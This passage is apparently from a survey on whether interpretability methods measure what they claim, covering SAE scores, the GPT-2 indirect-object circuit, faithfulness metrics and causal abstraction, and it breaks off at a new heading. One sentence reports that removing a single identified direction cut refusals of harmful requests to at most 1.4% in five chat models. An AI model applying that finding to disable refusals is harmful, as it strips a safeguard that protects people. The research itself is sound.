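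The score varies little between runs. Five runs on one SAE with different random seeds gave a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation s of 0.004. If two SAEs get one run each, their scores must differ by about 3.93s, or 0.016, before the difference is unlikely to be noise. But an SAE with random encoder weights, adjusted so that the usual number of latents was active, scored 0.694 in the shuffling experiment, much closer to the trained SAE's 0.790 than to zero. The scores of SAEs trained on random networks raise the same concern.

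Two of the three SAEBench tests that do use the decoder proved unreliable. One measures whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading clue, such as a person's gender when it should identify their profession. On artificial data, this test ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. The other measures whether removing latents harms the probe for one concept more than the probes for related concepts. With 500 latents removed, its scores got worse as SAEs trained for longer.

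### From finding a latent to changing it

Researchers often find latents by choosing a behaviour, such as naming a country's language, and ranking latents by how closely their activity is associated with it. They then intervene on the top latents and expect the behaviour to change. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested this expectation.

Guo and colleagues open with an example in which Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed this probability. Removing the 23rd-ranked latent changed the activations only a quarter as much, but raised the probability to 0.403. They picked this example after the main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

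A high-ranking latent can have no effect on the output, as a tiny network shows. The network computes two numbers that are always equal on ordinary text, and its output copies the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't change the output. Ordinary text can't reveal this because the two numbers never differ on it. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which the observed data never vary, no score computed from those data can determine the intervention's effect without further assumptions about the network.

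Researchers who have the network's weights can estimate the effect directly:

α = E[Δ(h) · ∇F(h)]

Here h stands for the activations, Δ(h) is the change the researcher makes to them, and F is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of "Turkish". The gradient ∇F(h) measures how fast F changes for a small step in each direction, and E is the average over prompts.

Guo and colleagues removed single latents in four models and checked whether the output rose or fell as a gradient and a linear probe had predicted. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe did worse than chance partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. It read only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for latents that were active only earlier. The gradient describes the effect of small changes,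 and when the researchers raised latents to five times their maximum observed activation, most of its estimates were off by more than half.

Both strong and weak steering can have odd effects. When the researchers in the coffee study slightly amplified a tennis latent, the model's answer for its favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it changed to tennis only when they amplified the latent more. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested methods on known concepts and found that features usually responded to only one concept, but steering a feature often affected many. A coherent set of activating inputs is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a single causal role.

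### Massive activations: an error found and corrected

Some language models produce a few activation values far larger than the rest, often at the first token of a text. These massive activations draw the model's attention to particular tokens. As a result, a single direction accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied.

The trouble arises because an SAE can reconstruct this direction in more than one way. If the direction points east and an activation lies 10 units along it, one latent pointing east can reproduce the activation with a strength of 10. Two latents pointing north-east and south-east can also reproduce it, with strengths of about 7.1 each, because their north and south parts cancel. A TopK SAE limits how many latents are active but not how strong they are, so it does not favor the single latent, and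 different seeds produce different combinations.

Removing the north-east latent means the south part of the other latent is no longer cancelled, so the model's predictions get much worse. This makes the north-east latent look very important, although it arose by chance from the random seed. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another training run, compared with 27 of 50 chosen at random.

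The dominant direction also inflates reconstruction scores. An SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside that direction.

Delisle and Tan's correction removes the dominant direction from the activations, trains the SAE on what remains, and adds the direction back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Delisle and Tan also had one language model describe the 100 most important latents and another judge the descriptions, then swapped the models' roles. The table gives the average AUROC before and after the correction.

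| Model | Variation along one direction | Qwen describes, Mistral judges | Mistral describes, Qwen judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.521 → 0.722 | 0.586 → 0.699 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 0.470 → 0.727 | 0.665 → 0.715 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 0.835 → 0.742 | 0.831 → 0.733 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 0.551 → 0.732 | 0.669 → 0.743 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 0.800 → 0.760 | 0.789 → 0.751 |
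| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 0.761 → 0.768 | 0.728 → 0.757 |

The score on Pythia-1.4B rose from 0.551 to 0.732 because the correction changed which latents counted as the most important, not because the same latents became easier to describe. The new ones score about as well as latents chosen at random, whose average hardly moved (0.773 before and 0.755 after). The choice of judge also matters. GPT-2's score rose by 0.257 with one arrangement and by only 0.049 with the other, so the scores depend partly on the two language models used to produce them.

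Gemma-2-2B needed little correction because its most important latents already recurred in most runs. The small fall in its score is close to what chance could produce. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is more puzzling. Its score clearly fell, even though its dominant direction is as strong as GPT-2's. Llama's massive activations occur almost entirely at the first token, and the latents that reconstruct them are active almost only there. These latents may have raised the original score, because "the start of a text" is an easy description to write and check. If so, the lower, corrected score is more accurate.

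A correction that helps only some models may still be right. Regnault's mercury thermometers needed different corrections for different kinds of glass, and the same SAE procedure evidently has different errors on different networks. Before relying on a ranking of latents, researchers should therefore measure how much of the variation lies along one direction in that model and layer, and at which tokens. They should not apply the correction only where it raises the description score, because that would assume the score was already correct.

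Other tests support the explanation better. Delisle and Tan changed five top latents to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. The success rate rose from 0% to 37.5% on Pythia-1.4B but stayed at 64–65% on Gemma-2-2B. The explanation also predicts that the correction should do nothing where no direction dominates. In Pythia-1.4B's last layer, where the main direction accounts for only 11% of the variation, 96% of the top latents already recurred and the correction brought no improvement. Even after the correction, however, only 44% to 68% of all the latents in a dictionary recur in another run, depending on the model.

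## A circuit in GPT-2: whether the finding depends on the method

GPT-2 small is a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and across many such sentences the model prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attributes most of this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Other groups have retested this circuit of heads more than any other circuit in a language model, so the evidence on how far the finding depends on the method is unusually good.

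### From the repeated name to the answer

A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), crossing out the one that occurs twice, and answering with the one left. Wang and colleagues argue that the heads do much the same.

| Type of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal a repetition |
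| Previous token | 2 | Pass information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if researchers disable the name movers |

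Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output. They replaced one head's output with what it produces on a sentence containing three different names, but only along the direct route to a chosen later part of the model, and measured how much the preference for "Mary" fell. They then tested the proposed roles separately. For example, they used a name mover's weights to calculate what it would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

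The S-inhibition heads sent two signals, one for the position where the repeated name first occurs and one for the name itself. When both signals pointed to the wrong name, the model's output favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary". The position signal had more than twice the effect of the name signal.

If the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should lead it to make more errors. When a sentence like "Mary had a good day" was added, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, against 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. This is the kind of successful prediction Cronbach and Meehl wanted, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of it without knowing the circuit.

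### What the 87% means

Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues subtracted the score for the wrong name from the score for the right one and averaged the result over many sentences. This average, F(M), was 3.56 for the full model M.

To run the circuit C alone, the researchers switched off the other attention heads by mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over sentences that have the same template but three unrelated names. The average no longer shows which name occurs twice, but it keeps whatever the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next. The researchers left the model's other layers running, so the circuit they tested consists of 26 heads plus every part of the model that is not an attention head.

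They measured faithfulness as the gap between the model and the circuit:

|F(M) − F(C)| = |3.56 − 3.10| = 0.46

The circuit therefore keeps 3.10/3.56, or 87%, of the model's average preference for the right name.

A high percentage does not show that the circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative heads, and its gap was only 0.1. By faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit is better. They preferred the larger one because it behaves more like the model when both are damaged. Disabling the three name movers costs the full model only 5% of its preference, because the backup heads take over, and a circuit without backup heads can't reproduce that. Their completeness test requires the gap to stay small whichever set of heads K one removes from both:

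|F(M without K) − F(C without K)|

The 26-head circuit did well when heads were removed at random or one type at a time. But a search for the most damaging sets of heads to remove found some that left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, so parts of the model outside the circuit can also do the task.

### The same circuit with different scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and changed only the test.

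| Change to the test | Circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate single connections (edges) instead of whole heads (nodes) | Much higher |
| Insert activations from another sentence (resample ablation) instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore the word positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Use "John and Mary … John" instead of "Mary and John … John" | Higher |

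Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular word positions. When Miller and colleagues tested it in that form, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% is also a mismatch, because it means the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the whole model does.

Even the order of the arithmetic matters. In this invented example, the circuit and the ablation are the same throughout:

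| Sentence | Full model | Circuit | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 75% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 150% |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.0 | |

Dividing the averages, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 3.0/3.5, or 86%. Averaging the two percentages instead gives 112.5%, which would mean the circuit overshoots the model. Averaging percentages is riskier because a sentence on which the full model has almost no preference can produce an enormous percentage, and Miller and colleagues found a few in the tens of thousands. Both calculations hide that the circuit matches the model on neither sentence. The real circuit has this problem too, since its scores on individual sentences vary widely around the average.

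Some of these choices change what the circuit is being tested on. Replacing a head's output with zeros, for example, destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to supply that information as well as select the right name. Replacing the output with its average (mean ablation) keeps the information, so the circuit only has to select the right name. Miller and colleagues studied another circuit, which recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, and inserted activations from an athlete in a different sport. Doing this to the whole model gives 0% accuracy because the inserted activations point to a wrong answer. Inserting averages gives about 33%, the same as guessing.

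Percy Bridgman would have given these procedures different names, which seems right when they set the model different tasks. But the order of averaging and the number of sentences don't change what the model is asked to do. If the results depend on those choices, that is a weakness of the measurement, and using different names doesn't excuse it.

### Many explanations for one small network

It is unclear how many other circuits would work for this task besides the two with 13 and 26 heads. Nobody can check every possible circuit in GPT-2, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, could do so in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

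They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these subnetworks as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per subnetwork, or more than 45,000 in total. This is partly because there are several ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR. They looked for groups of neurons whose states matched the internal steps of either algorithm, even when they swapped in states from other inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

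These counts are generous because they treat a subnetwork with one extra connection as a new circuit, and the same algorithm in different neurons as a rival explanation. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there is little behaviour to test explanations against. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. The median number of circuit interpretations rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow them to one either.

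An explanation, like an SAE dictionary, can be useful for prediction or control without being unique. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. But a researcher who says that a network uses one algorithm rather than another needs evidence that distinguishes the two, and a perfect score on these tests does not provide it.

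### New samples, new circuits

Regnault would have asked whether the same method finds the same circuit twice. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested this with EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. They applied it to three tasks, including indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

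For each task they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. Statisticians call this bootstrap resampling. They compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8, which corresponds to sharing about 89%.

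One reason for the instability is that a connection matters more in some sentences than in others. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, a connection's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With a faster gradient estimate, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Circuit discovery then keeps or drops each connection based on these noisy scores, so a small change in a score can change the circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes the same problem when researchers replace their examples with others that represent the same concept.

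The settings can matter even more than the sample. On a task that requires completing a year with a later one, two settings of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 connections in one Llama model. The circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet they disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. The results for indirect object identification in the same model are less informative because the circuits were poor. They had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

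Instability does not prove that several circuits are equally correct, because more prompts or better estimates might reduce it. If several circuits really were equally correct, they would remain so even with unlimited data.

### What an experiment can certify

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out what a limited number of experiments can establish about a mechanism. In their version of the name task, two sentences differ only in which name occurs twice, so they have different right answers. The researchers run the model on one sentence but, at the last word, replace the outputs of a chosen set of heads with those heads' outputs from the other sentence. The swap succeeds if the model changes to the other sentence's answer. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set for which the swap succeeds more often than a chosen threshold, such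 as 90%.

At that threshold, GPT-2 small needs three heads. Five models with the same design, which differ from one another only in their random seeds, need two. All six get at least 98.9% of the answers right, so similar performance does not imply the same circuit. The three heads do not contradict the earlier 26, because this test covers only heads that carry the answer at the last word, not those that detect the repetition earlier.

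The general result concerns a quantity D*, the average information that one trial provides for telling the real mechanism apart from the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. It assumes the best available choice of experiments. To certify a true claim with an error rate of at most α, a procedure that is sure to succeed eventually needs, on average, at least

ln(1/α) / D*

trials. At an error rate of 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3, so if D* is 0.01, the procedure needs at least 300 trials. If D* is zero, no number is enough. He and colleagues built a pair of networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs had identical probabilities for every input at a given delay. Watching inputs and outputs at that delay could never tell them apart, but recording one internal unit could.

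The work needed to certify a claim also depends on how close the claim is to being false. Halving the gap between a set's success rate and the threshold makes certification take about four times as much work. The type of claim matters too. Showing that at most three heads are enough requires only one set of three that works, but showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every head individually and every pair. In larger models, ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

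Researchers usually test their candidates on a batch of prompts and report the results. He et al. found that this supported claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Testing many sets also makes it likely that one will look good by luck. Their own procedure accounts for this, and in seven chat models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, it certified 220 of 223 claims that they had written down in advance.

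Such a certificate applies only to the chosen intervention, sentences and threshold. With the threshold at 95%, one model's circuit size went from two heads to three and back to two during training, while its accuracy hardly changed. A certificate that some set of heads is sufficient also does not show whether other sets would do as well. In their result on refusal, removing one certified direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4% in five models, but this does not show whether other directions would do as well. He and colleagues have largely solved the statistical problem for claims of this kind, but someone still has to decide whether "the smallest set that passes this test" is what people mean by a circuit.

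### Networks with known circuits

Interpretability researchers have tried to create fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water used to calibrate thermometers, by building networks whose circuits they already know. One tool, Tracr, converts a short program into the weights of a small transformer without any training. A circuit discovery method applied to that transformer should find the connections that the program uses.

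Even here, the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues examined a Tracr model that takes a string of letters and computes, at each position, what share of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every string. This connection seems essential when its signal is replaced with zeros, because the program breaks, but unnecessary when the signal is replaced with the one from another string (resampling), because nothing changes. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but tested discovery methods that used or approximated resampling, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, all three methods found the circuit perfectly. Boiling water has a similar limitation as a fixed point for thermometers, since one has to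 specify the air pressure.

*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 transformers trained to implement known circuits. On these, ACDC, which removes connections one by one if doing so barely changes the output, did much better than some rival methods and about as well as EAP-IG.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, combined both approaches in a benchmark. It includes a model trained to contain a known circuit for the name task, along with four ordinary language models. For the ordinary models, the benchmark fixes the prompts and the substitute inputs, and defines faithfulness as

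f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a difference in output scores, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated network gets 0, and one that matches the full network gets 1.

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different aims, so they report two scores, each calculated over circuits of many sizes. One rewards circuits for performing the task well, and the other penalises any departure from the full model, in either direction. The difference matters for GPT-2's negative name movers, because a circuit without them may perform the task better, even though they are part of what the model does.

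In these tests, methods that estimate each connection's effect or learn which connections to keep were the best at finding circuits. In a separate test of how well methods locate particular variables, SAE latents did no better than ordinary neurons. A shared benchmark makes such comparisons fairer, but the choices it standardizes may still be wrong.

Success on known circuits may not transfer well to ordinary models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared ACDC and EAP-IG on a copying task in Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters. With circuits of the same size, ACDC's kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy and EAP-IG's only 2–15%, although the two methods had been statistically indistinguishable on *InterpBench*. The tasks and scoring differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the methods' relative performance evidently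 did not carry over. There is also no particular reason for a model built around one known circuit to have backup heads, which were among the main complications in GPT-2.

*InterpBench* concludes, more cautiously, that a method that fails on its models will not work on the most advanced ones either. Known circuits are therefore useful for rejecting methods, but a method that passes still needs testing on ordinary models.

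### One mechanism at different grains

Two circuits that differ in their details may still describe the same mechanism, just as two city maps can show different streets and both give a correct route to the station. But this is hard to test, and without a test it could be used to excuse any disagreement between circuits.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which a model is given a sequence of words, some unrelated words and then the start of the sequence again, and has to supply the next word. They varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and used partly different connections, which looks like evidence of separate mechanisms.

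However, connections found using only words of one frequency also helped with words of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between rare-word and common-word inputs also did not disrupt the copying. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the method returns one of several interchangeable sets of connections each time it runs.

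To check that their analysis could detect more than one mechanism, the researchers also trained small transformers either to copy from the prompt or to give a memorised answer, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same analysis detected the difference. This control makes the defence much more convincing, though the main test could have missed differences in accuracy smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points.

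They also found that a common way of scoring circuits hides such variation. Keeping every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, instead of only the connections the method selected, can raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Much of the apparent success then comes from connections outside the circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues review mixed evidence on indirect object identification. One study tracked the task during the training of Pythia models of several sizes and found that the algorithm stayed much the same while individual components changed. Another found that different sentence templates produce systematically different circuits in GPT-2 small. The algorithm (detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other) may therefore be a more stable finding than the list of 26 heads.

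Describing circuits more coarsely can make them less specific to a task, however. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components are consistent across a task's prompts, but that circuits for different tasks overlap heavily, and removing one harms performance on other tasks as much as on its own. Removing circuits made of single neurons harms their own task far more than others, but few of the neurons recur from prompt to prompt. Agreement between coarse circuits may therefore partly reflect components that the model uses for almost everything, just as the activity wheel gave similar readings for rats' hunger and thirst. One could check this directly by disabling the 26 heads and seeing whether GPT-2 gets worse at unrelated tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are". *Case Study* lists this as untested in its scorecard for the circuit.

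## Causal abstraction: whether a formal definition settles the matter

Researchers who disagree about a circuit often disagree about what would count as finding one. Atticus Geiger and others have tried to avoid this second disagreement by defining in advance what it means for a network to implement a particular algorithm. Their theory, causal abstraction, treats both the network and the algorithm as sets of variables, some of which determine others. Roughly, the network implements the algorithm if every change to the algorithm's variables corresponds to a change in the network that has the same effect.

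Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network and ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as making the matching change to the algorithm and running that.

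### Swapping one variable

Their main example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It shows two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm for solving it uses two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the first pair matches, and B₂ records whether the second does. The algorithm answers "yes" when B₁ and B₂ are equal.

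To test whether a network has a counterpart of B₁, researchers use an interchange intervention:

1. They run the network on a base input, such as two identical shapes and two different faces. B₁ is true and B₂ is false, so the answer is "no".
2. They run it on a source input, such as two different shapes and two identical faces. B₁ is false and B₂ is true, so the answer is again "no".
3. They run the base input again, but replace the activations thought to hold B₁ with those from the source.
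4. They make the same swap in the algorithm. B₁ and B₂ are now both false, so the algorithm answers "yes", and the network should too.

The network gives "no" for each input on its own, so a "yes" after the swap is good evidence that the swapped activations do the job of B₁. Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Guessing would give about 50% here. At 100%, the algorithm is a faithful explanation of the network under the interventions tested, according to *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024).

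The third step requires knowing which activations hold B₁. Geiger and colleagues describe a hand-built network where this is easy. If numbers x₁ and x₂ stand for the first two items, one neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another x₂ − x₁, and each replaces a negative result with zero. Their outputs are equal only when the items match, so together the two neurons hold B₁. Earlier work found no such groups of neurons in a network trained on the puzzle, but found the variables after rotating the axes of the activation space. The method, distributed alignment search, trains the rotation so that swaps along the new axes produce the algorithm's answers.

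### When any translation is allowed

A rotation is only one way to translate activations into variables, and the definition allows any translation that can be reversed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that this freedom makes the definition nearly empty. Any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
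- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

The proof constructs the translation. Different inputs produce different activations, so an activation vector identifies its input. The translation can therefore encode the input's identity in every new coordinate. The input determines B₁, so the coordinate assigned to B₁ contains the information needed to compute it.

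A swap then creates a combination that no input produces, with one coordinate from the source and the others from the base. The translation has to map this combination back to activations, which the designer can choose. If the algorithm would output "yes" after the swap, the designer picks activations for which the network already outputs "yes". Unused activation vectors never run out, because there are countably many combinations but uncountably many activation vectors for each answer. The network doesn't have to compare B₁ with B₂, since the designer has already worked out the answer.

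Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a computer could learn such translations in practice. They trained a small three-layer network on a version of the matching puzzle. With rotations, IIA for the two-variable algorithm fell substantially at the third layer, as if that layer no longer encoded B₁ and B₂. With a reversible non-linear neural network as the translation, IIA was nearly perfect at all three layers. On a network with random weights, the most complex translation still gave an IIA of over 80%.

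Another algorithm, which copies the first item into a variable before computing the answer, stayed at around 50% whatever the translation. Geiger and colleagues cite the experiments as evidence that the translations guaranteed by the theorem are strikingly hard to find. Their claim fits this algorithm but not the others, and the translation network may have been too small for this one.

The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to work out who receives something, as in the GPT-2 circuit, and the algorithm's one variable recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Among Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the larger ones learned the task, yet untrained models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. For the largest model, a translation with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout training, although the model only began to learn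 the task at around step 3,000.

These cases are arguably more damaging than the theorem, which does not cover them because it assumes that the network solves the task. A model with random weights has no method for working out who received the mango, so the translation must have learned one. IIA with a flexible translation therefore fails the same kind of comparison with a chance baseline that was a problem for sparse autoencoder scores.

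### What could justify a restriction

This is the coordination problem again. In X = f(Y), X is now the algorithm's variable, Y is the network's activations and f is the translation between them. If f is unrestricted, it can be chosen to make the activations match the algorithm, just as a thermometer maker who could space the degree marks freely could make an alcohol thermometer agree with any theory of heat.

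The usual response is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so it can easily use whatever a weighted sum can extract. Linear translations have also worked for many tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment and grammar. But some small networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols non-linearly, with a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model. This is weak evidence that none exist, because most of the search has used linear tools. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoders, principal component analysis and rotation-based alignment search all produce linear features.

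In the experiment on the largest Pythia model, IIA with linear translations roughly followed the model's accuracy during training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear view, but they admit they cannot justify the intuition formally. Even linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may have been learning part of the task too.

Researchers could instead allow complex translations but penalize their complexity. The debate over probes produced several ways to do this, and researchers have already applied one of them, the control task, to causal abstraction. A simple version would subtract the IIA that the same kind of translation gets on an untrained network, so the eight-layer translation would score about zero on the name task. This comparison is useful and needs no theory of how networks store information, but it doesn't determine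 how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex translation. If a rotation scored 85% and a two-layer translation 95%, nobody has a principled way to choose between them.

A third requirement is that the translation work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, IIA was low, so the translation had evidently memorised names. People want an explanation to predict what happens in new cases. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by using B₁ and B₂, the child should also solve it with arrows that point up or down. Geiger and colleagues want an account of an algorithm to support such predictions. They accept the theorem, and are even willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that the theorem assigns to it, but they deny that every such claim explains much.

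Of the three requirements, this one seems the easiest to defend, because it does not depend on a guess about how networks encode information. But researchers still have to decide which inputs count as new cases of the same task. And if the formal definition is so easy to satisfy, most of what they wanted to know depends on the requirements they have added to it.

The definition also has trouble identifying mistakes. Suppose a network solves the puzzle except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. The natural description is that it uses the simple algorithm and misrepresents that pair. But a longer algorithm that includes the exception would match the network perfectly, and under that description the network never misrepresents anything. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that calling this an error requires preferring the simpler algorithm even though it fits slightly worse.

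### Variables that the swap creates

Even a swap along a single direction may mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a swap can create a variable instead of finding one. If the activations on inputs A and B have strengths p_A and p_B along a direction v of length 1, patching from A into B gives

patched activation = activation on B + (p_A − p_B)v

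Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is +1 on input A and −1 on input B, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is 0 on both inputs, but the answer would change if it rose to 1. Patching either neuron alone doesn't change the answer. Let v point diagonally between them. A and B differ by √2 along v, so patching A's value along v into B adds 1 to each neuron and moves B's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The answer changes as if v held the variable, although the network normally uses neither neuron to tell the inputs apart.

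Makelov and colleagues reported a case of this in GPT-2. A direction in one of its layers of neurons seemed to encode the order of the names, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that held up in further tests, so they objected to relying on the patch's effect alone, not to patching itself.

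Wu and colleagues replied that the proposed test for illusions also rejects correct answers. The test splits the direction v into an effective part, which influences the next layer, and a part that doesn't. It classifies v as illusory if patching the effective part alone has much less effect than patching v. In a toy network from the original paper, an input x produces the hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The third value obviously carries the signal. When x is 1, patching in the third value from an input of 5 raises the output to 5. Patching only the effective part of that direction raises it to 1.8, so the test would classify the obvious answer as an illusion.

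They also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. IIA for the suspicious directions was between 0% and 4.2%, which they would have read as a failure to find anything. When they repeated the experiment, the residual stream gave about 70%. Makelov and colleagues had relied on how far the patch moved the scores of the two names, but a shift of 46.7% on that measure went with an IIA of only 4.2%. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

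These are good objections to the test and the examples, but they do not show that a high IIA rules out an illusion, and later work found cases where it does not. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented rule that no competent English speaker follows: a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The paper looks for this rule in Pythia-1B using a linear translation, made up of a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. The resulting swaps had a strong effect on held-out sentences, because the translation had linked a direction that separates the sentences by gender to one that controls the number of the verb. The paper proves that a linear translation can always make such a link if the inputs are separated clearly enough and a suitable direction for steering the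 output exists.

Unlike the rule about verbs, the second case looked plausible. To add 27 and 64, one carries a 1 from the units to the tens. If a swap removes the carry, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible translation found one. When the researchers removed its two dimensions, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Backup components might have hidden some of the damage, but a further check also suggests that the model doesn't use this variable to carry. The researchers could use the same information about carrying to change answers by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would do.

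The invented rules are useful controls. If a translation fits an absurd algorithm as easily as the proposed one, its success is weak evidence that the model uses the proposed algorithm rather than another. Neither control proves that the model has no carry variable, because the model might store one in a non-linear form.

### Axioms for an interpretation

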